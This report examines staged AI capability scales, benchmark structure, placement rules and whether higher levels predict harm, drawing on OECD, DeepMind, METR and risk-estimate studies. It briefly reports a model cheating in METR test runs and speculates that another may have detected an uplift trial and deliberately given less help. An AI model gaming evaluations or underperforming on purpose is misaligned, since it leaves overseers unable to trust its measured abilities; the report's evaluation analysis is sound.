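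Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove the effect of time from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. The first principal component, which is the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation, accounted for 90 percent of it. After he subtracted from each score the amount predicted from the model's release date, the share fell to 77 percent. Improvement over time therefore explains part of the common dimension, but most of it remains.

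Krakauer compared models from separate periods on four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92 percent of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 percent among those from the next six months, and 64 percent among those released after that. One would expect this decline if developers had begun to specialise, but the last group contains only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a second dimension.

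He also examined what was left of the five-benchmark scores after removing the common component. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were then negative, and the average was −0.24. This average is weak evidence of specialisation. The component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it forces each model's remaining scores to add up to nearly zero, and even random noise would then give an average correlation of about −0.25. The positive correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science (0.59) and school arithmetic with coding (0.53), which suggests two clusters of ability in addition to the general one.

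### How many dimensions?

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies the same kind of analysis to a larger set of benchmarks. The first component accounts for about half the variation, and every benchmark contributes to it positively. The second component is only slightly larger than random data would produce. Models that score high on it do better at computer use and office tasks, and worse at vision and the hardest mathematics, than their general capability would predict. The five highest-scoring models are all Anthropic's Claude models, and the lowest is GPT-5.

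The analysis offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI counts the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

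If one ability underlies all the others, a system that reaches level 4 very probably meets the requirements of level 3. If developers build each ability separately, a system with higher-level abilities will have the lower-level ones only while developers keep paying for both. A company that trained a model for one lucrative use could leave it without abilities required at levels far below the highest it reaches.

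Other researchers use factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden quantities that would explain the correlations between tests. They disagree about how many there are:

- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds one factor, with 75 percent of the variation, in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks.
- *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also supports one factor, but with leftover links between particular tests that the factor does not explain.
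- *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews a study with two factors, in which a general one accounts for 65.6 percent of the variation. It also reviews a 2023 study by Burnell and others that found three factors in 29 models, though the fit was weak.
- *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) finds three factors in the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor accounts for 47 percent of the variation and fits poorly.

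The choice of tests explains much of this disagreement. The ten benchmarks in the first study are all standard measures of general ability, and the study treats their strong agreement as a limitation because many of them measure the same thing. The safety benchmarks include tests that trade off against each other. Models that score well at refusing harmful requests tend to score badly on a test of whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A scale of overall "safety levels" built from these tests would have to rank one kind of failure above the other, and the scores don't determine which should come first.

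### What people find hard

These studies compare AI models with one another, but many staged scales describe their levels by human performance. Most people do almost perfectly on the abstract visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmark and little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models have had the opposite pattern. No single order of difficulty fits both groups, so an order that fits models well does not carry over to a scale that includes people. A model that is strong in some areas and weak in others that people find no harder is uneven only relative to the human order of difficulty.

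An extension of the ECI from August 2026 replaces the single capability number with four: abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, the ability to carry out long tasks as an agent, and older question-answering tests. It also includes nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. The best models scored above every human group on science. On agent tasks they were only about level with skilled generalists, and on abstract puzzles they probably scored higher than average adults but still lower than experts. Ranking the same models by their science scores alone would have put them above human experts overall.

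The exact positions are uncertain. Only 6 percent of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the four dimensions became stable only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. Current models also lacked scores on the tests that define the fourth dimension. The raw scores, which do not depend on these assumptions, also show the basic mismatch between people and models. On the hardest version of GPQA, skilled generalists scored 22 percent, slightly worse than random guessing, while the best model scored about 95 percent.

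### Stages that could arrive in another order

OpenAI's five stages put conversation first, followed by reasoning, agents, innovation and organisations. One objection is that these are separate outcomes, not successive steps. Press reports described the reasoning stage roughly as solving problems at the level of someone with a doctorate. Many people work independently without that ability, and grocery shops and taxi companies operate without anyone on staff who has it. An AI system might also produce new ideas before it could work alone for several days. To call the stages levels, OpenAI would need a reason to think that each one depends on the earlier ones.

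Products have so far appeared in roughly the order of OpenAI's levels. Chatbots came first, early reasoning models such as o1-preview appeared in late 2024, and developers released a wave of agents in 2025. But the order of release at the frontier does not prove that agents need the reasoning ability of the second level. Developers may have released chatbots first because they were easier to build or sell.

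Individual systems fit the sequence less well. AlphaZero (2017) found surprising new strategies in board games, arguably something like innovation within a narrow domain, but it could not hold a conversation, which is the first stage. More recently, Epoch AI's second component separated several Claude models from GPT-5. The Claude models, released in 2024 and 2025, were better at agent tasks and worse at advanced mathematics than their general capability would predict, while GPT-5 tended toward the opposite pattern. Whether reasoning or agency came first would therefore depend partly on whose models one examined.

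In the 2026 results, the answer also depends on which test is used to measure reasoning. If the test is scientific questions, the best models have passed human experts at reasoning but only roughly match skilled generalists as agents, which fits OpenAI's order. On abstract puzzles, the models roughly match skilled generalists at reasoning too, so neither stage clearly comes first. OpenAI has published no test that would decide between these readings. The objection is strong against the claim that the stages must come in this order, but weaker against the claim that they roughly have.

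The OECD's scales have a related problem. The OECD explains that the lower levels describe steps AI has already taken and the upper levels describe steps still to come, which is why its experts placed every current ability at level 2 or 3. The lower levels are therefore ordered partly by history, and the upper levels by forecast. The experts' forecasts seem to have differed, since their scales place the end of hallucination at different levels.

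Some of the OECD's own ratings also do not fit the order. Language models could already solve problems described in everyday language, a level 3 requirement for problem solving, but the experts kept them at level 2 because hallucinations made them too brittle. On creativity, the experts put AlphaZero at level 3 and the much newer language models at level 2. Some vision systems had limited level 4 abilities but were not reliable enough to be rated level 4. These ratings are defensible if a system must meet most aspects of a level to reach it, but a reader who sees only the number cannot tell that the system can already do part of what the next level describes.

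### Why gaps remain as models improve

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, gives a reason to expect uneven profiles to persist, contrary to a common reply that they are temporary and better models will fill the gaps. He imagines tasks along a line, with "knowledge points" scattered at random where the AI has the right answer. Between two points, the AI has to guess from the neighbouring points, and its expected error is largest in the middle of a wide gap.

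Gans illustrates the consequence with a bridge whose supports are alternately 2 metres and 8 metres apart. The average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across covers 80 percent of the distance on the long spans, so the average span they experience is 6.8 metres. Likewise, a user's randomly chosen tasks fall in wide gaps more often than in proportion to the number of those gaps. If the knowledge points fall at random, the gap around a typical task is on average twice as long as the average gap.

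Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The average span the walker experiences falls to 3.4 metres, but 80 percent of the walk is still on the longer spans. Similarly, a more capable AI makes smaller errors overall but is just as uneven in relative terms. It could move up a level and still fail at a task close to ones it does well.

Gans's account is a theoretical model, not a measurement of any particular system. It also assumes that new knowledge points land at random, whereas developers can look for weaknesses and train on them. Such training would fill known gaps faster than the model predicts but would do little for gaps that nobody has tested for. Unevenness of this kind does occur in practice. Gans cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but worsened their performance on others that seemed similar.

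### How far a higher level implies the lower ones

The inference is safest when two models are several years apart, or when the levels are stricter pass marks on the same test. It is reasonable, but far from certain, for current models tested on similar tasks. When the tasks are of different kinds, a high score on one is a reason to expect competence on the others, but a test is still needed to confirm it.

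A model that usually outperforms another can be ranked above it, but the ranking does not show that either model can do every task people find easier than the hardest ones it can do. A buyer choosing between two products may need only the ranking. A hospital that wants to know whether a model with expert-level medical knowledge can also keep a simple appointment list needs evidence of how the model performs on that task.

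## How a system is placed on a level

To place a system on a level, assessors turn test results and examples into one number. They choose the tasks, decide how much help the system gets and score its attempts. Then they compare the scores with those of people, combine them and apply a cut-off. Two teams can disagree at any of these steps and put the same system at different levels. The OECD's ratings are a good example because it has published its reasons for each one.

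### Choosing the tasks

The evidence behind the OECD's nine ratings differs greatly from scale to scale. Thousands of tests exist for language, so the language team sampled half of the roughly 40 types of task into which researchers divide the field and examined at least one major benchmark for each. Creativity has no comprehensive benchmark, so its team collected examples of AI systems. The OECD based its rating for knowledge, learning and memory on an analysis of how AI systems work internally, inferring what they could store, retrieve and learn. This method shows which functions a system's design makes possible, but not how well the system performs them.

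Vision has some of the most systematic evidence. The OECD's vision team drew 120 applications from a database of more than 600 and graded each one. It deliberately picked applications that did their own task fairly robustly, so the sample probably overstates how well vision software works in general. The team also graded 32 component abilities, such as locating objects and analysing motion, based on its own reading of the literature, a survey of computer scientists, and answers from ChatGPT-4o.

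Researchers make their shared tests of language harder as AI improves, and the OECD notes that this can change the level a test corresponds to. A score is therefore evidence for a level only if the version of the test is known.

### Test conditions

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made up of game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test by presenting the task, keeping track of what has happened and carrying out the model's moves.

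The lower score comes from the foundation's standard harness, which does not favour any company's models. The higher score comes from a harness with features that OpenAI designed for managing context, the information available to a model at each step. The foundation published both scores on the same day, so the gap does not reflect any improvement in the model.

If a level required 90 percent on this benchmark, Astra would reach it with one harness and miss it with the other. Which score to use depends on the question. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and the foundation treats its score as the comparable one. But a regulator who wants to know what skilled users could do with the model should pay more attention to the higher score, because other users might build similar software. A buyer needs the score for the version on sale. The OECD's rule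 requires consistent and reliable performance but does not specify the conditions.

### What counts as success

METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI models work on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and the model cheated in some of the test runs. METR's estimate of its time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how the analysis treated the cheating. On a scale with levels for work that takes a person a day (8 hours), a week (40 hours) and a month (about 170 hours), these estimates would put the model at three different levels.

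Each of the obvious ways to treat cheating can bias the estimate. If cheating counts as failure, the estimate may be too low, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. If it counts as success, the model gets credit for work it did not do. Leaving out the affected runs avoids both problems but may leave an unrepresentative set of tasks, since models may cheat more on some kinds of task than on others. METR had also warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the two higher estimates are uncertain for that reason too.

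Even without cheating, a time horizon depends on the success rate it requires. Suppose that a model's chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person *t* hours is:

8 / (8 + *t*)

The model has a 50 percent chance of completing an 8-hour task, so its horizon is 8 hours at that success rate. At 80 percent its horizon is 2 hours, and at 99 percent it is about 5 minutes. If a level requires completing a full day's work, this model reaches it under a 50 percent bar but falls far short under an 80 percent bar. If horizons doubled every four months, the stricter bar would delay reaching the level by eight months.

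The choice of bar can also reverse the order of two models. Suppose a second model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + (*t*/6)²). Its horizon is 6 hours at 50 percent and 3 hours at 80 percent. The first model is ahead at the 50 percent bar but behind at the 80 percent bar, because the second is more likely to succeed on short tasks but its chance of success falls faster on long ones.

A higher bar is sensible for work that is hard to check, such as a payroll, but it is not always the more cautious choice. Someone using a model to break into a computer system may be able to try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 20 percent chance of success, ten attempts give an 89 percent chance of at least one success. The model would still count as unable to do the task under an 80 percent bar.

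### The comparison with people

A system can outperform people and still be placed on a low level. Programs that plan logistics by explicit rules are superhuman at that work, but the OECD puts them at level 2 for problem solving because someone has to set out the problem for them in technical terms. The OECD treats greater speed or accuracy at things people can already do as a quantitative advantage, which AI often has even at the lowest levels. DeepMind's grid compares performance on the task itself, so the same logistics programs could qualify as Superhuman Narrow AI.

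Tests designed for people can also mislead when used on AI. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* notes that ChatGPT outperforms most students on tests like PISA, the OECD's international assessment of 15-year-olds, but asks whether AI could manage a classroom of rowdy children. The OECD points out that problem-solving tests often omit tacit knowledge, such as common sense and everyday experience, although human expertise depends on it. Exams for people can leave it out because nearly everyone who sits them has it. A person and an AI system with the same exam score may therefore differ greatly in what else they can do. The OECD has occasionally used human assessments to evaluate AI, but it values them mainly as models for new tests.

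### Combining the evidence

The OECD's overview requires most aspects of a level to be met for placement, but its chapter on method requires all of them. For language, the two versions cannot be reconciled by applying "most" to each system and "all" to AI as a whole, because the experts knew of weaknesses in the most advanced language models and gave no example of another system that made up for them.

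Small differences in wording can also affect which level a system is placed on. The OECD's summary of level 3 for language requires "advanced logical and social reasoning ability", whereas the full scale requires only some forms of problem solving, logic and social reasoning. A model that reasons well about some problems and badly about others could meet the full description but not the summary. The experts also treated language models' inability to learn dynamically as a shortcoming. On the full scale, continuous learning first appears at level 4, and level 3 requires only the kind of retraining that language models already receive.

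On the problem-solving scale, a system's level depends on whether it is rated by its strengths or its weaknesses. Language models would be at level 3 for their grasp of problems described in everyday language, but the OECD considers them closer to level 1 in the kinds of problem they can handle. *From PISA to AI* puts them at level 1. The published rating is level 2, which reflects rule-based planning programs.

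The vision team's data would also support different ratings. Half of the 120 applications were at level 2, and many were at levels 1 and 3. Only three were at level 4, and none were at level 5. A rating based on the median or the most common level would be 2, and one based on the highest level would be 4. The OECD chose 3 because it is the highest level at which some systems perform robustly. That is a reasonable way to describe the state of the art, but a buyer who assumed that a typical product was at level 3 would probably overestimate it.

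A numerical cut-off would not remove all doubt, because test results vary by chance. Suppose a level requires a system to pass at least 80 percent of a very large set of tasks, and testers use a random sample of 50. A system that can pass 75 percent of the full set would still pass at least 40 of the 50 about a quarter of the time. A system that can pass 85 percent would pass fewer than 40 about one time in eight. Testing more tasks would make both errors less likely. Testers could also report that a result is too close to call, as the OECD partly does when it says that language models are at the lower threshold of level 3.

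### The nine ratings and their average

The OECD's published ratings describe AI in November 2024:

| Ability | Level | Systems behind the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models such as GPT-4o |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o and similar models; social robots such as AIBO |
| Problem solving | 2 | Rule-based planning programs |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models and agents |
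| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models and other generative AI |
| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in controlled factories |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation |

The ratings range from 2 to 3, with a sum of 22 and a mean of 2.44. The levels are ordinal, so "halfway" from level 2 to level 3 has no clear meaning, and the mean can't show that AI had come almost that far. If the OECD relabelled level 3 as level 4 and moved the higher labels up to match, the order would stay the same but the mean would rise to 2.89.

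The mean also depends on how the OECD divided up human ability. Knowledge, learning and memory share one scale. If each had its own scale and received the same level 3, the mean of the resulting eleven ratings would be 2.55. Leaving out vision and the two robotics scales from the original nine would give 2.5. Very different profiles can also have the same mean. AI with one ability at level 5, one at level 3 and the other seven at level 2 would still average 2.44, though it would fully match people in one area.

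No single system has the profile in the table. The level 3 for creativity is based on AlphaZero, and the level 3 for language is based on language models. The OECD's published accounts put language models at 3 for language, 2 for social interaction, 1 for problem solving, 2 for creativity, 2 for metacognition, and 3 for knowledge, learning and memory. On those six scales, language models have a mean of 2.17 and a minimum of 1, while AI as a whole has a mean of 2.5 and a minimum of 2.

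The OECD suggests that level 5 on every scale could serve as a benchmark for AGI. Nine specialised systems could meet that benchmark by each reaching level 5 on a different scale, even if none of them was general. To avoid this, the OECD would have to require one system to reach level 5 on all nine scales.

The OECD nevertheless plans to calculate the gap between the level AI has reached and the level a job requires. In one example, a teacher adapts lessons to different students, a task the OECD tentatively puts at level 5 for language and social interaction and level 4 for problem solving. Using the published ratings for AI, the gaps are 2 for language, 3 for social interaction and 2 for problem solving, for a total of 7. An advance of one level on any of the three scales would cut the total by one, even if one advance took a year and another took twenty.

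The OECD's 2026 measure of how exposed occupations are to AI uses an index of such gaps across all nine abilities. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports an index of 2.0 for production occupations and 6.4 for community and social service occupations. A difference that large may well remain if the levels are numbered differently, but the difference between food preparation at 2.5 and sales at 2.6 is much less likely to. A small gap also does not mean that one product could do the job. A job that needed level 3 creativity and level 3 language would show no gap on either scale, even though AlphaZero has the creativity and language models have the language ability.

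The ratings are also old. The OECD planned its first update for the beginning of 2026, and *From PISA to AI* said the next edition would cover reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1. In mid-2026, the OECD still described the indicators as a beta version, with the first full version to follow. Its project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, presented the new exposure measure but no new ratings. The update therefore seems to be late, and until it appears, the nine numbers are best treated as a record of AI in 2024.

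### Profiles measured against people

DeepMind's 2026 cognitive framework, by Burnell and colleagues, avoids some of these problems by giving each system its own profile across ten faculties. A language model would get no credit for what AlphaZero can do, and a strength in one faculty would not hide a weakness in another. Because every faculty uses the same comparison group, "above the median", unlike the OECD's level 5, would also mean the same thing throughout the profile.

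The human sample has to be large, especially for the highest levels. If testers compare a system at exactly the median with 100 people, it will usually beat between 40 and 60 of them, which is accurate enough to show that it is roughly average. But only about one of the 100 should beat a system at the 99th percentile, so a single lucky or tired participant can change the result. With 1,000 people, about ten should beat it, which makes a claim about the 99th percentile much more reliable. Testers would have to recruit all those people and test them on every faculty.

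A profile still requires a placement rule within each faculty. Memory, for example, includes both holding a phone number in mind for a few seconds and recalling an event from last year. A system might score at the 95th percentile on one memory test and the 20th on another, so someone must decide how to combine the results.

### A minimum in every family of tests

A policy often needs a yes-or-no answer, which a profile does not give. One solution is a level gate, a rule that a system reaches a level only if it meets a minimum in every family of tests. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* uses gates that require a system to meet several conditions at once. Suppose that a system scores 95 on reasoning, 90 on coding and 40 on remembering instructions. Its average is 75, so it would pass a rule that required an average of 70 but fail a gate that required at least 60 in each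 family.

A gate suits jobs in which one weakness can spoil the whole result. An assistant that writes excellent code but forgets an instruction not to delete files is a poor choice for unsupervised work. But a gate could be a bad way to detect danger. A model might be extremely good at finding security flaws but fail the gate because it was weak at languages, and a regulator who used the gate to decide which models needed safeguards would miss that model. The gate for a dangerous ability should include only the tests that bear on that ability.

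Gates also become harder to pass as the number of families grows, even for systems that meet all the minimums. Suppose such a system takes ten tests and has a 95 percent chance of passing each one. If the results are independent, it will pass all ten only about 60 percent of the time. Longer tests would make these errors rarer. Allowing retakes would also help qualified systems, but it would let more unqualified ones through.

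Grouping tests into families can also hide a weakness. If memory and reasoning belong to the same family, and the gate depends only on the family's average, a strong reasoning score can make up for a poor memory score. Whoever defines the families therefore decides which weaknesses can keep a system from reaching a level.

### An explicit theory of the ability

Another remedy is to define what makes a task require more of an ability before looking at who can do it. The OECD's metacognition scale comes closest. Hernández-Orallo, who also proposed the ratio scale for pattern-finding problems, developed it with Kexin-Jiang Chen. They identified three sources of demand: choosing and monitoring a strategy, judging whether one is likely to know an answer, and working out which information is relevant. They then described the demand at each level without mentioning AI or human performance.

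Hernández-Orallo and Chen then tried the method on three benchmarks. One tested whether language models could identify the information needed to answer a question, another whether they recognised facts that nobody could know, and the third whether they could reason about conflicting evidence. The researchers estimated how much metacognition each question required and compared the models' results with those estimates. They also looked at general benchmarks to check that the questions were sensitive to metacognition and not just to general difficulty.

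A placement based on the estimated demands of test questions is easier to dispute with evidence than one based on a list of impressive examples, because it predicts which questions the model should do well on. A model at level 2 for metacognition should do well on questions that demand little of it and worse as the demand increases. If the model fails a level 3 question only because the question includes difficult algebra, the failure is weak evidence about its metacognition. If success has no relation to the estimated demand, either the estimates or the theory must be wrong.

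The method still leaves room for judgement. The full account of the scale puts models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at levels 2 to 3, while the overview puts the most advanced language models at level 2. The OECD acknowledges that real metacognition is hard to tell from rules of thumb that produce the same answers. A model might say "I don't know" because it has assessed its own knowledge, or because questions with a certain wording were usually unanswerable in its training data. Testers could change the wording to see which explanation fits better.

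### Agreeing in advance what would settle a claim

Disputes over AGI would be easier to resolve if the parties agreed on what evidence would count before they saw the results. The criticisms of DeepMind's levels in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* suggest that any placement rule should specify how test results determine a level, and that a company that builds the systems should not control the process.

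The OECD, which sells no AI models, does better on the second criterion than on the first. It claims the indicators let policymakers independently verify what technology leaders say about AI, but a rule based on "most aspects" is too vague for that. A company and a ministry could agree on every test result for a model and still disagree about its level.

The OECD has opened a public repository to which researchers can submit benchmarks, and its expert group will judge whether to use them. It also plans a regular survey of experts and a testing programme for levels that lack good tests, with development due to start in 2027. The survey could show how much the experts disagree, which a single published rating does not show. These measures would add evidence, but they will not settle a dispute about how to combine it.

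An agreement would have to specify the benchmark version, the harness and the required score for a claim about GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it would also have to specify how to treat runs in which the model cheats, and which success rate defines the time horizon. The parties would need to choose the human comparison group and the rule for combining results, and appoint someone independent to apply that rule. They could still revise a poor rule later, provided they published the old result alongside the new one. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a system had moved up a level because it had improved or because the rule had changed.

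## Whether a higher level predicts more harm

Two teams may agree that a model is at level 4 without knowing whether it will do more harm than a model at level 3. Policies that require stronger safeguards at higher levels are based on the assumption that it will. This is plausible because a more capable model can help with more harmful tasks. But harm also depends on who can use the model, what they try to do with it and what obstacles they face, which capability levels don't measure.

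### What evidence would show it

Whether a level predicts harm is a question of predictive validity. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues argue in *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measured. A high score on olympiad mathematics is reasonable evidence that a system can solve textbook algebra problems, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert. The claim that level 4 models cause more harm than level 3 models goes even further beyond what was tested. It also has legal consequences, because the EU's AI Act uses benchmarks as one indicator of systemic risk. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that the classification may become meaningless if the benchmarks don't capture that risk.

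In a direct test, assessors would assign levels to a group of models before release. People who did not know the levels would record the harm involving each model over the next year or two. Researchers would then check whether the levels had predicted that harm better than simpler measures, such as release date, training compute or number of users.

Any test of whether a higher level predicts more harm must compare the level with simpler predictors, such as the number of users. If level 3 models were involved in 10 serious incidents among 5 million users, and level 4 models in 40 among 40 million, the level 4 models would have four times as many incidents but half as many per user. Someone who knew only the number of users would also have expected more incidents from the level 4 models.

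No published study appears to have tested whether a higher level on a staged scale of AI predicts more harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) states that the link between measured capabilities and real-world harm is still difficult to model, partly because real tasks have vague goals and outcomes that are hard to measure. Incident records could supply some of the missing data. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) codes 1,901 AI incidents by the kind of capability involved, such as generating content or identifying faces. To test a staged scale, researchers would also need to know the level of the system in each incident.

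Test scenarios offer weaker evidence, because they rate models' answers rather than measure effects on people. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) scored 15 models on scenarios about human rights, with separate scores for capability and for avoiding harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. GPT-6.1-sol had the best capability score, but it was barely safer than Kimi-K2.6, which scored 1.06 points lower on capability. On these scenarios, a model's capability would have been a poor guide to how safe its answers were.

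The safeguards that companies add at higher levels would complicate even a good study of real harm. If a company adds strong safeguards to every level 4 model because the scale correctly identified a danger, those models may cause less harm than level 3 models. Researchers could then wrongly conclude from the records that the scale is useless. They could avoid this by comparing models with similar safeguards, or by running controlled trials with the safeguards switched off.

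### From ability to harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, set out the steps between a model's ability and the harm people do with it. For each kind of attack, they calculate the expected harm in a year as:

number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The harm that AI adds is the harm expected with AI minus the harm expected without it. AI could add harm by drawing in people who would not otherwise have tried to cause it, by making attempts more likely to succeed, or by making each success more damaging.

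Anterola and colleagues then multiply the result by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a public API, which lets customers send requests to a model on the developer's computers. It is higher for open weights, which anyone can download and modify, because users can remove the safety features. It is much lower when only vetted customers have access.

The harm a model adds can depend heavily on how it is released, as an invented example shows. Without AI, criminals attempt a certain fraud 1,000 times a year, 5 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs $200,000, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. A level 4 model on a public API raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 8 percent, which brings the expected harm to $24 million, or $14 million more than without AI. If open release doubles that added harm, it rises to $28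 million, and if restricting the model to vetted customers cuts it to a hundredth, it falls to $140,000.

The harm differs by a factor of 200 across these cases, even though the level is the same. A less capable model could also do more harm than a more capable one. If a level 3 model would add $2 million in harm on a public API, its open release would add $4 million, almost 29 times as much as the restricted level 4 model.

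Vetting keeps out some attackers better than others, which a single release factor would not show. Anterola and colleagues assume that vetting removes 99.9 percent of the added harm from low-skilled criminals but only 91 percent from states, whose agents can pose as legitimate customers.

### An estimate for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues apply the method to cybercrime. They start from an outside estimate that it costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide that sum among ten kinds of attack, choosing values that add up to the total, and then assume how much AI would add to each. For a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, they obtain these figures:

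| Who can use the model | Estimated added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with open weights | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through a public API | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, through an API with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion |

The estimate depends much less on capability. Anterola and colleagues measure capability by a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which Mythos Preview completed in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten. On a public API, the estimated added harm is $67.9 billion for a model like Mythos Preview, $55.9 billion for one like GPT-5.5, and $49.9 billion for one that never completes the attack. About 73 percent of the $67.9 billion comes from common attacks such as phishing, and the simulation results don't affect the assumptions about those attacks.

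Moving from no completed attacks to six in ten therefore raises the estimate by 36 percent, while moving from vetted customers to open weights multiplies it by more than 400. The authors chose the release factors without measurements to support them and call their values illustrative, so neither comparison is an empirical finding.

The importance of capability also depends on how much AI helps people who protect computer systems, which the estimate leaves out. If better defences cancelled all the extra common attacks, a model like Mythos Preview would still add about $18.25 billion a year in harm through a public API, but a model that never completed the simulated attack would add only about $0.25 billion. A capability level based on the simulation would then separate a very harmful model from a much less harmful one. Judging how much the level matters would therefore require evidence on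 how well defenders cope with AI-assisted phishing.

The model is also not fully consistent internally. It uses the six successes in ten as a 60 percent success rate for real intrusions into company networks, but when Anterola and colleagues multiply separate estimates for each phase of such an attack, they get about 8 percent. They do not resolve the sevenfold difference.

They are therefore cautious about what the figures support. Their firmest conclusion, which holds across the whole range of starting estimates, is that publicly releasing such a model would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. They take the $1 billion from a Californian law that applies it to a single incident, so it is only a rough reference point for a yearly total. They base their proposed minimum threshold for cyber risk on the first complete runs of the simulated attack, not on the dollar figures. No model released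 before 2026 had achieved a complete run.

### Too little evidence for biological attacks

Anterola and colleagues give no estimate for biological attacks. Cybercrime is frequent enough for researchers to correct a forecast against recorded attacks, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can observe how often people attempt them, how often the attempts succeed or how much harm they typically do. Experts can estimate all three, but there are no outcomes to check their estimates against.

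Tests of biological knowledge only partly show whether AI makes an attack more likely to succeed. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. If planning already succeeds half the time without AI, perfect advice on planning can at most double the chance that the whole attack succeeds. AI could increase that chance far more by helping with a practical stage that succeeds only 1 percent of the time. Yet most existing tests cover the stages that depend on information, and the leading models have nearly reached the maximum score on some of these tests. A model could therefore reach a higher level on the tests while the chance of a successful attack hardly changed.

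This is only partly reassuring, because some stages offer several routes to the same result, and an attacker who fails at one route may succeed with another. Laboratory automation and specialised design software may also lower the practical barriers. Anterola and colleagues recommend monitoring those barriers rather than assuming they are permanent.

Uplift trials measure how much better people do at a task with an AI system than they would without it. They come closer to measuring danger than written tests do. Anterola and colleagues report that participants in Anthropic's trials scored 1.82 times as high on laboratory protocols with Claude Opus 4, and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic judged the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, even though scores on a virology test had risen with each model, from about 35 to 38 to 42 percent. The trials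 were small, so chance may explain the drop. The newer model may also have detected that it was being tested and given less help than it could.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The best direct test of uplift in biology is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks related to making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had access to a fully equipped biosafety level 2 laboratory and worked without human guidance. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could use language models. That group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

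The main outcome was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference is far too small to show that AI hurt or helped. Among people with AI, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of those without it, although this difference could also be chance. People with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

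Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a later analysis and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with a slight disadvantage, no effect or more than a doubling. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success on the central tasks.

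Other findings from the study help explain the weak result. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, probably because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended wrong materials, and novices may not have been able to spot the errors. Among participants with AI, those who used it more did not do better at growing cells. A model's score on expert questions can therefore overstate how much it helps a beginner, who has to know what to ask and when to distrust the answer.

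This trial also comes closest to testing companies' biological danger levels. As a precaution, Anthropic had placed Claude Opus 4 at its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI had treated GPT-5 as "High" for biological risk. Participants could use Opus 4 from the start and GPT-5 for roughly the last two weeks. The trial found no clear sign of the large uplift that such levels suggest, but it was too small to rule out a moderate one.

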